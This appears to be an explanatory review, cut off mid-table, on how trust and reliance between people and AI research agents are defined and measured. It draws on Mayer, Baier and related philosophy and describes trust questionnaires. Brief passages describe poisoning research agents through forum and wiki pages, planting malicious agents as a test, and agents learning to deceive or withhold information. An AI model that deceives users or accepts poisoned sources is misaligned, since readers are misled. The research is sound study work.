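# Trust between people and AI agents, and between AI agents: how reliance and influence are measured

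## What trust, reliance and influence mean when one party is an AI agent

Researchers in psychology, engineering, philosophy and computer science study how far people and AI agents depend on what they tell one another, and whether they are right to. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies an old observation to AI: nobody has the time or skill to find out everything at first hand, so people depend on scientists, journalists and other experts. AI systems have now joined these sources. They search, weigh and summarise information for people, and increasingly take their own information from other AI systems. Measurements of trust often disagree, partly because researchers use the word "trust" for an attitude, an action and a change of mind, and any of these can occur without the others.

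### A report on a knee treatment

Suppose someone with a painful knee is thinking of paying for a course of injections and asks an AI agent for a report on whether they work. The agent splits the question among three sub-agents. One looks for clinical trials, another for side effects, and the third for advice from medical bodies. Each searches the web, reads some pages and sends back a summary. The lead agent merges the summaries and gives the user a four-page report with links to the sources.

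An AI agent is a language model with tools. Developers train a language model on very large collections of text and then adjust it, with examples and rewards, until it answers questions and follows instructions. Training leaves a great deal of information in the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), so the model can answer questions without looking anything up. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 account of the company's own product, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model requests a search, gets the results, chooses its next step and continues this way until it stops.

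*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent's loop to three possible actions: search the web, fetch a page or stop. It distinguishes deep-search agents, which look for a particular fact, from deep-research agents, which read widely and write a report. Formally, the report is r = f(q, D), where q is the user's question and D is the set of documents the agent has gathered. Commercial deep-research agents include products from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), the designs are converging on one cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising.

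The knee agent is also a multi-agent system, in which several agents exchange messages or divide a task. In Anthropic's version, the lead agent drafts a plan, saves it, and writes a task description for each sub-agent. The sub-agents search in parallel and report back. The lead agent merges their findings and either launches another round or passes everything to a citation agent, which matches claims to places in the documents. Other designs divide the work differently. *AgentWeave* (2026) describes a separate consolidation agent that removes repetition and settles conflicts in the evidence. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), reader agents extract snippets, an aggregator condenses them into mini-reports, and a writer composes the final text from evidence that has been condensed twice.

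Marchal and colleagues at Google define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and shapes what others know. They base the definition on effects because scholars still dispute whether an AI system can hold justified beliefs.

### Who depends on whom

The user sees one question and one answer. Behind them are at least nine separate places where one party depends on another.

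| Who depends | On whom or what | For what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Lead agent | A fair answer that leaves out nothing important |
| User | The agent's developer | A product built to serve the user |
| Lead agent | User | A true and full account of the problem |
| Sub-agents | Lead agent | Clear instructions |
| Sub-agents | Search engine | A ranking that puts good pages near the top |
| Sub-agents | Authors of the pages | The truth about knees |
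| Lead agent | Sub-agents | Faithful summaries of pages it has not opened |
| User | Citation agent | Links that support the sentences beside them |
| User | Sub-agents and authors | Everything above, at second hand |

Several of these links have already failed in practice. When Anthropic's lead agent gave a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Human testers also noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms (pages written to rank well in search engines) over academic papers that ranked lower.

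The person with the bad knee may be depending, through two agents, on an anonymous stranger in a forum. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions on eleven topics to three open research systems. Between 17 and 23% of the web addresses they retrieved led to pages that members of the public write or edit, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, and a few of these pages came up repeatedly across questions. The pattern also held for medical information.

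Yu and colleagues list three ways merging can fail. The agent may rely on an early or prominent source and overlook others that contradict it, fill gaps with material from its parameters that no retrieved page supports, or drift away from the question as it reads more text. They would judge a report by its grounding in the retrieved documents D, its consistency across sources and its completeness as an answer to the question q. Grounding compares the report only with the documents the agent collected, so a report can be perfectly grounded even if those documents are bad.

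The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who approves a design from one agent and never rereads it. A second agent then writes code to that design. By using the code, the programmer still relies on the first agent, through the second. Who trusts whom therefore depends on the piece of work and on what happens to it next. A sub-agent's guess about side effects does little harm while the user can still see that it is a guess, but once the lead agent has based a recommendation on it, an error in the guess can make the recommendation wrong.

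### Trust and trustworthiness

Most later work takes its definition of trust from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about managers and employees. The paper defines trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The first party, the trustor, expects the second, the trustee, to do a particular thing that matters to the trustor, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the trustee.

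Vulnerability means having something to lose. The knee patient could lose money and perhaps some use of the knee, while a person who asks the same question out of idle curiosity is hardly trusting anyone. Mayer and colleagues also insist that trust is more than prediction. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the reaction, and for that reason they keep bad news to themselves. Taking a risk doesn't always involve trust, either. A farmer who sows takes a chance on the rain, but there is no other party to trust. Philosophers dispute whether an AI agent is enough of a party to be trusted or can only be relied on, and most people who build instruments to measure trust have gone ahead without an answer.

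Trust is also specific to an action. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) follows a common philosophical analysis in which trust relates a trustor, a trustee, and an action the trustor expects. Mayer and colleagues say that anyone asked "Do you trust them?" should ask back, "Trust them to do what?" A user might trust the agent to find trials but not to work out a dose.

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in a trustee that make trust well placed. Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of candidates to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within some domain, such as finding the relevant trials and reading their results correctly. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable, such as reporting the one trial that contradicts the rest. These qualities can vary separately.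 An agent could be very able and cite its sources scrupulously, yet its benevolence could be questionable because it belongs to a company that sells injections.

Trustors can only judge these qualities as they perceive them, and some are readier to trust than others. Mayer and colleagues call this general readiness propensity, and expect it to matter most when the trustor knows nothing yet about the trustee. As the trustor gains experience, good outcomes raise the trustee's perceived ability, benevolence or integrity, and bad ones lower it. With the knee report, though, the user learns almost nothing about the agent if the knee improves after the injections, because it might have improved anyway.

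*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) extends the model from people to machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. It replaces ability with performance (what the machine does), integrity with process (how the machine works and whether that method suits the situation), and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it).

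Benevolence is difficult to apply to an AI agent. Lee and See held that automation has no intentions of its own and carries only those of its designers. On that view, a question about the agent's benevolence is a question about its developer. Users may still see motives in the agent itself, because people readily attribute them to machines that talk. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can now give an agent confidence, warmth and apparent empathy regardless of its competence. People use these cues to judge human advisers, but in an AI agent they are poor evidence of competence or benevolence.

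### Reliance, calibration and influence

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on another party's output or handing it a task. Mayer and colleagues connect this to trust by proposing that the trustor takes the risk if its trust exceeds the risk it perceives in the situation. Lee and See describe the steps in between. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, which is an attitude, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it. That intention leads to reliance unless something intervenes. For example, an operator may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

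People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See give two examples of too much reliance: pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground. Their example of too little is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost the benefit of using them.

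*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives the standard terms for reliance on advice. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice because one can tell the difference. That last condition matters because a user who accepts all 100 reports from an agent that is right in 95 of them does very well but shows no ability to spot the five bad ones. Researchers have devised several formulas to distinguish such a user from a discerning one, most of which compare the user's decisions before and after the advice.

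Calibration is the match between how much a party is trusted or relied on and how reliable it is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. In their terms, a user whose trust barely changes when the agent's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% has poor resolution. A user who has one overall level of trust in the agent, and does not distinguish between its summaries of trials and its arithmetic, has low specificity. In both cases, average trust can look about right while the user trusts particular reports too much or too little.

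Influence is a change that one party causes in another's beliefs or decisions, whether or not the change is for the better. Marchal and colleagues cite evidence that language models already shift people's political beliefs and choice of words. Mirsky and colleagues observe that selective disclosure can change a decision even when every disclosed fact is true.

The knee report shows how these things separate. Imagine that it goes to several people in the same position.

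One user thinks AI agents make things up. But the clinic wants an answer by five o'clock, and the user has no time to check the agent's report and no other information, so they follow it and book the injections. This user relies on the agent without trusting it. Someone who saw only a log of the user's actions would infer complete confidence, although the user would report none on a questionnaire.

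Another person trusts the agent and would follow its advice on most matters, but has a sister who is a physiotherapist and follows her advice instead. This is trust without reliance, and the same two instruments would err in the opposite direction.

Another reader intends to ignore the report and, as planned, puts off any decision until a doctor's appointment next month. Every sentence in the report is true, but it has six paragraphs on side effects and only one on benefits. The reader now thinks the injections are dangerous, yet would sincerely tell a researcher that the report had made no difference. The researcher could detect the influence only by comparing the reader's current opinion with their earlier one, or with the opinions of similar people who never saw the report.

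A person who has already decided on injections may read an AI agent's report in favour of them and go ahead. A researcher who measures reliance by counting how often people agree with the agent would count this as reliance, even though the agent did not change the person's decision.

Mayer and colleagues argued in 1995 that researchers need a survey or something like it to measure trust, because trust is a willingness and can't be seen, but must measure risk-taking by what people do. Neither measure can replace the other, and measuring influence requires a comparison that neither provides.

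### Three directions, and what "mutual" can mean

Most research concerns people's trust in AI, but the table of dependence also includes AI systems that depend on people and AI systems that depend on each other. The lead agent depends on a person when it takes the user's account of the knee as true, as does a sub-agent when it finds that a surgeon and a forum member disagree and has to give one of them more weight. When the lead agent accepts a sub-agent's summary, it depends on another AI system. V and colleagues treat dependence between agents as a separate class because an early error can pass down the chain without a person seeing it. They also include organisations as trustors, such as a hospital that lets its staff use such reports.

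The standard model of trust gives little support for calling the relation between user and agent mutual trust. Mayer and colleagues describe trust as running one way, from a given trustor to a given trustee, and state that they did not design their model to examine mutual trust. Lee and See write that, between people, each side is aware of the other's behaviour, intentions and trust, and considers how its own actions will look. They found "no such symmetry" between people and machines.

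Their best evidence is an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan from 2000. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another human operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. People who thought they were dealing with a human were more likely to hand over the pump if they believed that others saw them as untrustworthy. That belief made no difference when people thought they were dealing with a machine.

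Some of the asymmetry has since narrowed, because an agent's output can depend on everything the user has written to it, whereas a pump controller does not respond to its operator's reputation. But *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) suggests that people may still expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. It cites a repeated game in which people cooperated more with bots than with human partners, but only until the researchers disclosed that the partners were bots.

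"Mutual" can therefore safely mean that each party depends on the other. The user acts on what the agent reports, the agent acts on what the user reports, and a researcher can vary what one reports and observe how the other responds. Using the word to mean that each party knowingly accepts a risk at the other's hands would need much more argument, because an AI agent may have no attitudes and it is unclear what it has to lose. If the lead agent relies on a bad summary, the person whose knee is in question bears the loss.

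When an AI system is the one doing the trusting, researchers can study the part of trust that shows in behaviour, which is how readily the system acts on another's word without checking it, in a task that would fail if the word were false. They distinguish stated trust, which is what a person or model says about its trust, from revealed trust, which is what its choices show. For example, a language model writing a report on injections will readily state how credible it finds an anonymous forum post. Its revealed trust is measured separately, by whether the report follows the post or the clinical trial that contradicts it, and that choice is what affects the user.

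## Whether an AI agent can be trusted or only relied on

Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust an AI agent or can only rely on it, as a farmer relies on rain. If they can only rely on it, a questionnaire about their trust in it may have no trust to measure. Marchal and colleagues think AI agents can be trustworthy and describe what that would require. Many philosophers of trust give reasons to think that nothing without motives or responsibilities could be trustworthy.

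### What would make an AI agent trustworthy

Marchal and colleagues start from two senses of "epistemic agent". In the narrow sense, an epistemic agent works on its own beliefs by questioning them and looking for better reasons. In the broad sense, it changes something outside itself, such as shared knowledge or people's standards of evidence. Their two-part definition uses the broad sense and requires independent pursuit of knowledge-related goals and an effect on what others know. The agent that wrote the knee report meets both parts, because it chose its own searches and its readers formed new beliefs about injections.

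This definition leaves out motives and responsibility. The omission rests on functionalism, the view that what makes something honest or competent is what it does, whatever goes on inside it, and on reliabilism, the view that a belief or an output is justified if the process that produced it reliably reaches the truth.

Marchal and colleagues foresee nine roles for such agents: scientists, historians, journalists and forecasters, archivists, educators, cultural creators, companions, influencers, and epistemologists, who would study the limits of knowledge. Some of this has already begun, and they cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of published US news articles. The archivist's role is less familiar but could matter as much, because an agent that reorganises a library's records affects what later readers can find. Autonomy would vary within a role. For instance, a person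 might give an influencer agent its worldview but let it hold thousands of personalised conversations on its own.

An agent in any of these roles would have to meet three conditions. The first is demonstrable competence. Testers could give the agent questions that experts have already sorted into settled, disputed, and settled except among a vocal fringe, and check whether it sorts them the same way and can explain why the disputed ones are disputed. They could also tell the agent that the new pope is Leo XIV and check whether it revises whatever else depends on who is pope. Finally, they could plant a malicious agent among those that supply its information and check whether it notices and warns the user.

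The second condition, falsifiability, means that the agent presents its conclusions so that someone could prove them wrong. On request, it should explain how it reached a conclusion, chose its sources and weighed conflicting evidence, and what would show the conclusion to be wrong. But a language model can write a plausible account of its reasoning that has little to do with how it got the answer. A good test would therefore check the account against the agent's behaviour. If the knee agent names one large trial as the reason for its recommendation, a tester can remove that trial from the documents, run the agent again and see whether the recommendation changes.

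The third condition is epistemically virtuous behaviour, which means that the agent is truthful, honest about the limits of its knowledge, and ready to revise its beliefs. Testers can compare how confident an agent sounds with how often it is right, or give it evidence against an earlier answer to see whether it changes that answer. Marchal and colleagues also want tests with several agents, because an agent may learn that deceiving others or withholding information helps it reach its goal.

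Competence corresponds to what Mayer and colleagues called ability, and virtuous behaviour is close to their integrity. Benevolence has no counterpart among the three conditions, which matters because the classic argument against trusting machines is about benevolence. An agent that answered every question truthfully, but chose which questions to look into based on a clinic's interests, might meet all three conditions. Marchal and colleagues discuss the user's interests separately, as part of aligning agents with human goals, and they admit that those goals can conflict, as when someone wants a quick answer today but a real understanding in the long run.

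Marchal and colleagues also think that trustworthiness lies partly outside the agent. Peer review and penalties for dishonesty help make human experts credible, and the researchers want similar institutions for AI, along with credentials for agents and records of where content came from.

### The argument that people can only rely on AI

The opposing argument has three premises and a conclusion:

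1. Someone who trusts risks betrayal, while someone who merely relies risks only disappointment.
2. Only a party that has motives, or that answers for what it does, can betray anyone.
3. An AI agent has no such motives and does not answer for what it does.
4. So people can rely on an AI agent but cannot trust it.

The first premise goes back to Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which argues that trusting people differs from merely relying on them because it means depending on their good will. To trust is to accept "vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier also imagines a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers who have no other shop may go on relying on it long after they have stopped trusting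 anyone, perhaps because they expect the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

Baier also describes trust as leaving someone discretion over how to look after a thing one values, which fits AI agents rather well. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has gone beyond that discretion, however kind the intention. Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his daily walks, gave him no discretion, but the user of a research agent lets it decide what to search for, what to read and what to leave out. An AI agent can therefore misuse discretion in a way that a clock can't, whether or not it can bear good or ill will.

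Philosophers give different versions of the second premise. Some, like Baier, say the trustee must have good will. Others say it must respond to a commitment, or treat the fact that someone is counting on it as a reason to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would accept talk of trust in robots only if such trust shares important features with trust between people. In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al also concludes that AI cannot be trusted, but argues that this is because trust has a particular function in human relationships that is missing between people and AI.

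### How well the premises hold up

*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* disputes the first premise and points out that philosophers have misread Baier, who wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down". A goalkeeper who trusts a defender to cover the near post may feel let down if the defender fails, but hardly betrayed. The same is true of someone who asks a stranger the time and gets the wrong answer. Betrayal requires loyalty, as when an author promises a journal a paper. If the author never writes it, the editor has been let down, but if the author writes it and sends it to a rival journal, the editor may have been betrayed.

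This is a good correction, and it covers trust in experts, the case that matters most here, which the paper counts among the kinds of trust that carry no risk of betrayal. But it doesn't show that AI can be trusted. The argument against trust in AI works almost as well with "let down" in place of "betrayed", since Kant's neighbours could not complain of being let down either. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* itself defines trust as making oneself reliant on someone within a joint enterprise, in which each party does what it is supposed to do. The dispute is then whether an AI agent can take part in a joint enterprise or is only a tool that the human participants use.

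Whether the second premise holds depends on how demanding a definition of trust one uses. Relying on someone's good will is not enough for trust, because a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Some philosophers therefore prefer much less demanding accounts. One defines trust as believing that something is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it. Another defines it as an unquestioning attitude, such as a climber may have towards a rope. People could easily trust an AI agent in either sense, but such trust gives a climber whose rope breaks no grounds for complaint, except against whoever made or sold the rope.

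Marchal and colleagues dispute the third premise on functionalist grounds. They argue that an agent which reliably behaves truthfully and humbly does the job of a truthful and humble person, regardless of its internal states. This has some force against the version of the argument that appeals to motives. People care about an adviser's motives largely because motives affect what the adviser will do when nobody is checking, or when honesty is against the adviser's interests. If an agent behaves well in those conditions too, it is hard to say what more the user needs from a motive. But the reply requires evidence from those conditions, because a confidence trickster also behaves well until the victim hands over the money. Marchal and colleagues concede that current agents mostly pursue accuracy as a means to something else, such as a reward in training.

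Functionalism is a much weaker reply to the version that appeals to responsibility. Being responsible partly means having a standing among other people, who can demand an explanation, withdraw a licence or ask for compensation, and good behaviour does not give an agent that standing.

*Intentional machines*, a defence of trust in medical AI, separates two objections that run together in this literature. One is that people cannot trust AI, because the idea is confused, and the other is that they should not, because it is dangerous. *Before and beyond trust*, by Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, is closer to the second. It argues that building the public's relationship with medical AI on trust is at best ineffective and at worst inappropriate. Someone could accept that argument and still think the idea of trusting AI is coherent.

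### Trusting the people behind the system

Perhaps someone who uses an AI agent trusts its developers, just as someone who crosses a bridge trusts its engineers and builders. That would get around the argument, but *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) explains why it may not work.

Koskinen begins with research teams in which no member can vouch for the whole result. Each scientist accepts work that they don't have the time, and often the expertise, to check. They need their colleagues to be honest and careful, and also to make acceptable value judgements, such as which kind of error is worse. Peer review and good record-keeping reduce this dependence, but somebody still has to trust the reviewers and record-keepers. On this view, which Koskinen considers widely accepted and finds convincing, collaborative science requires trust in people who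 can answer for what they do.

A scientist who does not understand an ordinary instrument trusts the people who designed it, because they do understand it. Koskinen argues that for many AI systems, no such person exists. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant about how the process reaches its results. The computations in a modern image classifier are too fast and complex for anyone to follow, including its developers. Koskinen's example is a small printed patch that looks like a psychedelic jumble to people but makes classifiers label almost any photograph containing it as a toaster. The researchers who designed the patch could not fully explain why it worked. A scientist who uses such a system therefore has nobody to trust who understands it well enough to take full responsibility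 for it.

One answer is that scientists can test an opaque system, compare its results with known ones and keep a record of its failures. Koskinen agrees that they do this, but replies that it establishes reliability and leaves out responsibility. Another answer is that human minds are opaque too, even to their owners. Koskinen has a better reply to this: scientists accept a claim because it has a public justification that others can examine, not because of what went on in someone's head. The output of an opaque system may have no such justification.

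Koskinen accepts that this reply also limits the problem. An AI system's opacity does no harm if the system only suggests a hypothesis that people then test by other means. Similarly, the opacity of the agent that wrote the knee report hardly matters if the user's doctor reads the trials the report cites, but it matters a great deal if everyone depends on the agent's judgement of what those trials show together.

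Koskinen shows that no developer can answer, in full knowledge, for every output. Users can still trust a company to test its agent honestly, publish the failures and withdraw the product when it goes wrong, and can feel let down if it doesn't. The company can do all of this without tracing any computation from start to finish. But this trust covers a particular answer only as far as the tests resembled the user's question.

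### Whether an AI agent can tell anyone anything

People learn most of what they know from testimony, or being told. Testimony usually involves someone who knows something, or claims to, and vouches for it. Freiman and Miller (2020) report in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* that the standard view in epistemology allows only humans to testify. A thermometer does not testify to the temperature, nor do tree rings to a tree's age.

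Talking machines are an awkward case for this view. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker called automated station announcements "fake testimony", because they sound like someone making statements when nobody is. Yet a passenger who learns that the voice is automated has no less reason to believe the departure times. Fricker thinks that reason depends on the announcement relaying something known. Her later talk *Real and Fake Testimony* (2023) extended the label to Alexa, Siri and ChatGPT.

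Fricker's airport case suggests a way to divide the claims in the knee report. When the agent correctly reports that a trial found no benefit after six months, it relays what the trial's investigators know, and the user can believe it on much the same grounds as the passenger. But the agent may also conclude that, on balance, the injections are worth trying. If no person has weighed that evidence and reached that conclusion, the agent isn't relaying anyone's knowledge, and the user needs another reason to believe it, such as the agent's record on similar questions.

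Freiman and Miller take a middle position. They say that machines can give "quasi-testimony", which works like testimony under some conditions but differs from it in four ways. Machine assertions are never imaginative or playful, they follow a script within a single context, they contain different kinds of error from those people make, and they come from something with no moral worth. The first two differences no longer hold for language models, which can joke, invent stories and change subject. The other two remain, but neither prevents people from learning from what a machine says. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, treats conversational AI as a challenge to theories that philosophers built around human speakers. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) calls AI systems "pseudoexperts" and observes that people must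 decide which of them to rely on, just as they must choose between human experts.

The distinction between trust and reliance matters for responsibility. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that if machines cannot be responsible for their actions, they cannot be accountable for the worth of what they assert either. On this view, a machine's assertion can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. Read strictly, this would mean that an accurate agent whose developer disclaims all responsibility gives its users no justification, however good its record. A reliabilist would find that absurd. The argument is more persuasive for actions that affect others, since a surgeon, for example, owes the patient more than a good average record.

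### People treat machines as social partners anyway

Philosophers disagree about whether AI can be trusted, but research under the name "computers as social actors" has found that people already apply social rules and expectations to machines. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and related findings. People perceive personalities in computers, and in virtual reality they shift their moral judgements to agree with a group of AI avatars, as they do with a group of humans. In one study, participants said that "I trust the AI" sounded natural and made sense, but that "I trust the moon" and "I trust the number five" did not.

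This last result undermines the inference from "AI cannot be a real party to trust" to "there is no trust in AI to study". The attitude belongs to the person, and it can exist and affect decisions even if the person is wrong about the machine. The result does not show that AI deserves trust, or even that it can be trusted in Baier's sense, because a whole population can talk as if something had intentions when it has none.

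Everett and colleagues therefore separate performance trust, which concerns whether a system works, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. In their usage, moral trust requires only that people judge the system as if it were a moral agent. They also separate both kinds of trust from whether the system merits trust. Developers can make a system reliable, but this doesn't guarantee that users will trust it. People also judge character quickly from slight cues, and do the same with AI, so a system can seem trustworthy without being so.

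### Starting from reliance instead

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some extra ingredient, and disagree about what that ingredient is. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) tries to avoid this disagreement by treating reliance as the basic relation and trust as a property that reliance has to a greater or lesser degree. To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do a certain thing, so people can rely on colleagues, microwave doors and tides.

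Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to help decide whether X-rays show COVID-19. Bob and his colleagues all follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but Bob takes far longer. He reads the technical documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has a data engineer build him a special interface. Bob and his colleagues rely on the system equally well, but his extra checking shows that he trusts it less.

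In this account, which builds on earlier work by Mariarosaria Taddeo and by Michele Loi and colleagues, the degree of trust T falls as monitoring m rises, and it rises with the stakes s, defined here as the gain the trustor expects after allowing for possible losses. The expected gain depends on the trustor's confidence. Suppose a user values a correct recommendation at 100 and a wrong one at minus 50. With 90% confidence in the agent, the expected gain is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, and with 60% confidence it is 40. So Bob's trust can grow if he becomes more confident in the system, even if hospital rules require him to keep making the same checks.

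This account is attractive because researchers can measure most of it, since checking takes time and leaves traces. They don't have to decide whether the trustee has a mind, and the trustor doesn't need one either. Taddeo originally developed the idea for interactions between artificial agents, and it fits the lead agent that accepts a sub-agent's summary without opening the pages.

Ferrario's account also has problems. It holds that all reliance involves some trust, but the user who booked injections at five o'clock because there was no time to check the report would ordinarily be described as relying on the agent without trusting it. That user did no monitoring, which raises T, but had little confidence, which lowers T, and the account does not settle which effect should outweigh the other. Someone who looked only at the checking would conclude that the user trusted the agent completely.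 Oddly, trust also rises if the value of a correct recommendation doubles, because the expected gain rises, although the user thinks no better of the agent than before. Ferrario acknowledges that the account still needs a theory of how people form their confidence, and that nobody has yet tested the quantitative version systematically.

Ferrario's proposal is best understood as a way to study dependence without first settling what trust is. It sets aside the good will and obligation that Baier was asking about, so it does not refute her.

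### Who answers, and what a questionnaire records

If the knee report overlooks a known risk and a reader is harmed, both sides of the dispute can agree that the agent will not apologise, pay or lose its licence. Some person or organisation has to answer for the error. That could be the developer, a clinic that passed the report on, whoever wrote the misleading page, or the user who never opened the links. Sparrow and colleagues warn that the use of AI may prevent anyone from attributing a claim to a human being, or may leave people answering for claims they never made. A doctor who must sign fifty AI summaries a day faces the second risk.

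The word "trust" can make this harder by suggesting that the agent has taken on a responsibility. That is a reason to use the word carefully, but the practical remedy is the same whether one says "trust" or "reliance". Marchal and colleagues, who do speak of trustworthy agents, also want public thresholds for acceptable error in fields such as medicine, and procedures for redress and correction. Those procedures need named people to run them.

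Some questionnaire items about trust suit AI agents better than others. A question about whether an agent is accurate can be asked of machines almost as it is of people, and researchers can compare the answers with the agent's actual accuracy. A question about whether it "cares about my interests" is harder to interpret. One respondent may be thinking of the program, another of the company that sells it, and a third may find the question silly but tick the middle of the scale, and all three could give the same score. Such an item can still predict what people do, and Everett and colleagues have good grounds for saying that the impressions behind it are real. But if Baier is right about what trust is and AI agents have no will of any kind, even a sincere answer describes only how the agent appears to the respondent, and the agent has no good will for researchers to check the answer against.

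## Questionnaires that ask people how much they trust an AI

The most direct way to find out how much people trust an AI system is to ask them. Researchers usually do this with a scale, a fixed set of statements that respondents rate one by one. There is no standard scale, and in a 2021 review Kohn and colleagues counted 30, along with many single questions. Two studies can therefore both report that trust rose even though their participants answered quite different questions.

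### How researchers build a scale

In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), Sun, Liu and colleagues set out to build a trust scale for systems such as chatbots, which people use partly as tools and partly as companions. They collected 63 statements from earlier scales of trust in machines and in people, and added nine from interviews and focus groups. Some statements were about performance ("The AI is reliable") and others about feelings ("AI is my close friend").

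Respondents usually rate items on a Likert scale, a row of numbered answers that might run from 1 for "not at all" to 7 for "extremely". Researchers reverse the numbers for negative items, so that a 2 for "The system is deceptive" becomes a 6, and then average the answers into a score.

First, though, they need to know which items belong together. Factor analysis treats each answer as the sum of two parts, one from a hidden attitude and one peculiar to the item:

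xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the answer to item i, F is the attitude (the factor), λᵢ is the item's loading on that factor, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the answer. In standardised units, two items that depend on the same factor should correlate at the product of their loadings. In Sun and colleagues' scale, "AI is my close friend" loads at 0.91 and "I feel that the AI is a part of me" at 0.88, so the two should correlate at about 0.80. An item about how quickly the AI works loads at only 0.57 on its factor, perhaps because people can find a system fast without trusting it.

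Sun and colleagues gave their 72 items to 1,546 people in China and the United States, found four factors and cut the list to 22 items. A pattern found by searching through one set of answers may be partly luck, so they tested the same four factors on another 1,426 people. The factors fit the new answers well.

A scale also needs reliability, which means that its items give consistent answers. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form it depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

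α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.55 give an alpha of 0.94, which is excellent. But a researcher can also get a high alpha by asking nearly the same question several times.

Validity is harder to establish because it concerns whether the score measures trust at all. Researchers check whether scores fall when a system behaves badly and whether they correlate with related attitudes. They also check whether scores predict what people do, and trust scales perform worst on this test.

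### The main instruments

In 2000, long before chatbots became common, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used scale for trust in automation. They analysed which words people connect with trust in machines and based the scale's 12 items on the results. Five items express suspicion, such as "The system behaves in an underhanded manner", and six express confidence, such as "The system is dependable". The last is "I am familiar with the system".

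*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this scale works for newer kinds of AI. In two studies, each with 270 people, participants read a short story about their own past dealings with an AI system. In one story, an assistant had recommended a phone plan that had poor reception and locked them in for six months. Average trust in that assistant was 3.4 out of 7, compared with 5.0 when its recommendation had been good. In another story, the assistant had put sponsored plans at the top of the list without saying so, and average trust was 2.8, compared with 5.1 when the ranking was honest. The scale therefore picks up both incompetence and dishonesty. Its weakest item was the one about familiarity, as might be expected, since people can be familiar with a system they distrust.

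Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2019) separates trust from the reasons for it. Only two of its 19 items, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", measure trust itself. The others cover the system's competence and predictability, the developers' intentions, and the respondent's familiarity with such systems and general readiness to trust them. An item such as "The developers are trustworthy" removes one ambiguity in questions about benevolence, because it is clearly about the developers and not the program.

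In Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, respondents rate how well words such as "reliable", "capable", "sincere" and "ethical" describe a machine. The words fall into two broad groups, close to what Everett and colleagues call performance trust and moral trust. Respondents can also answer "does not fit", so someone who thinks a program can't be sincere doesn't have to make up a rating. This is better than forcing an answer, but the average sincerity rating then includes only people who think a machine can be sincere.

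The four factors in the scale by Sun and colleagues are competence trust, affective trust (warmth and attachment), benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Some of the items, such as "My needs and desires are very important to AI", would have made little sense for the automated systems of 2000. Sun and colleagues also sorted the people in their second sample into six profiles based on the pattern of their four scores.

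| Profile | Share | Pattern of scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
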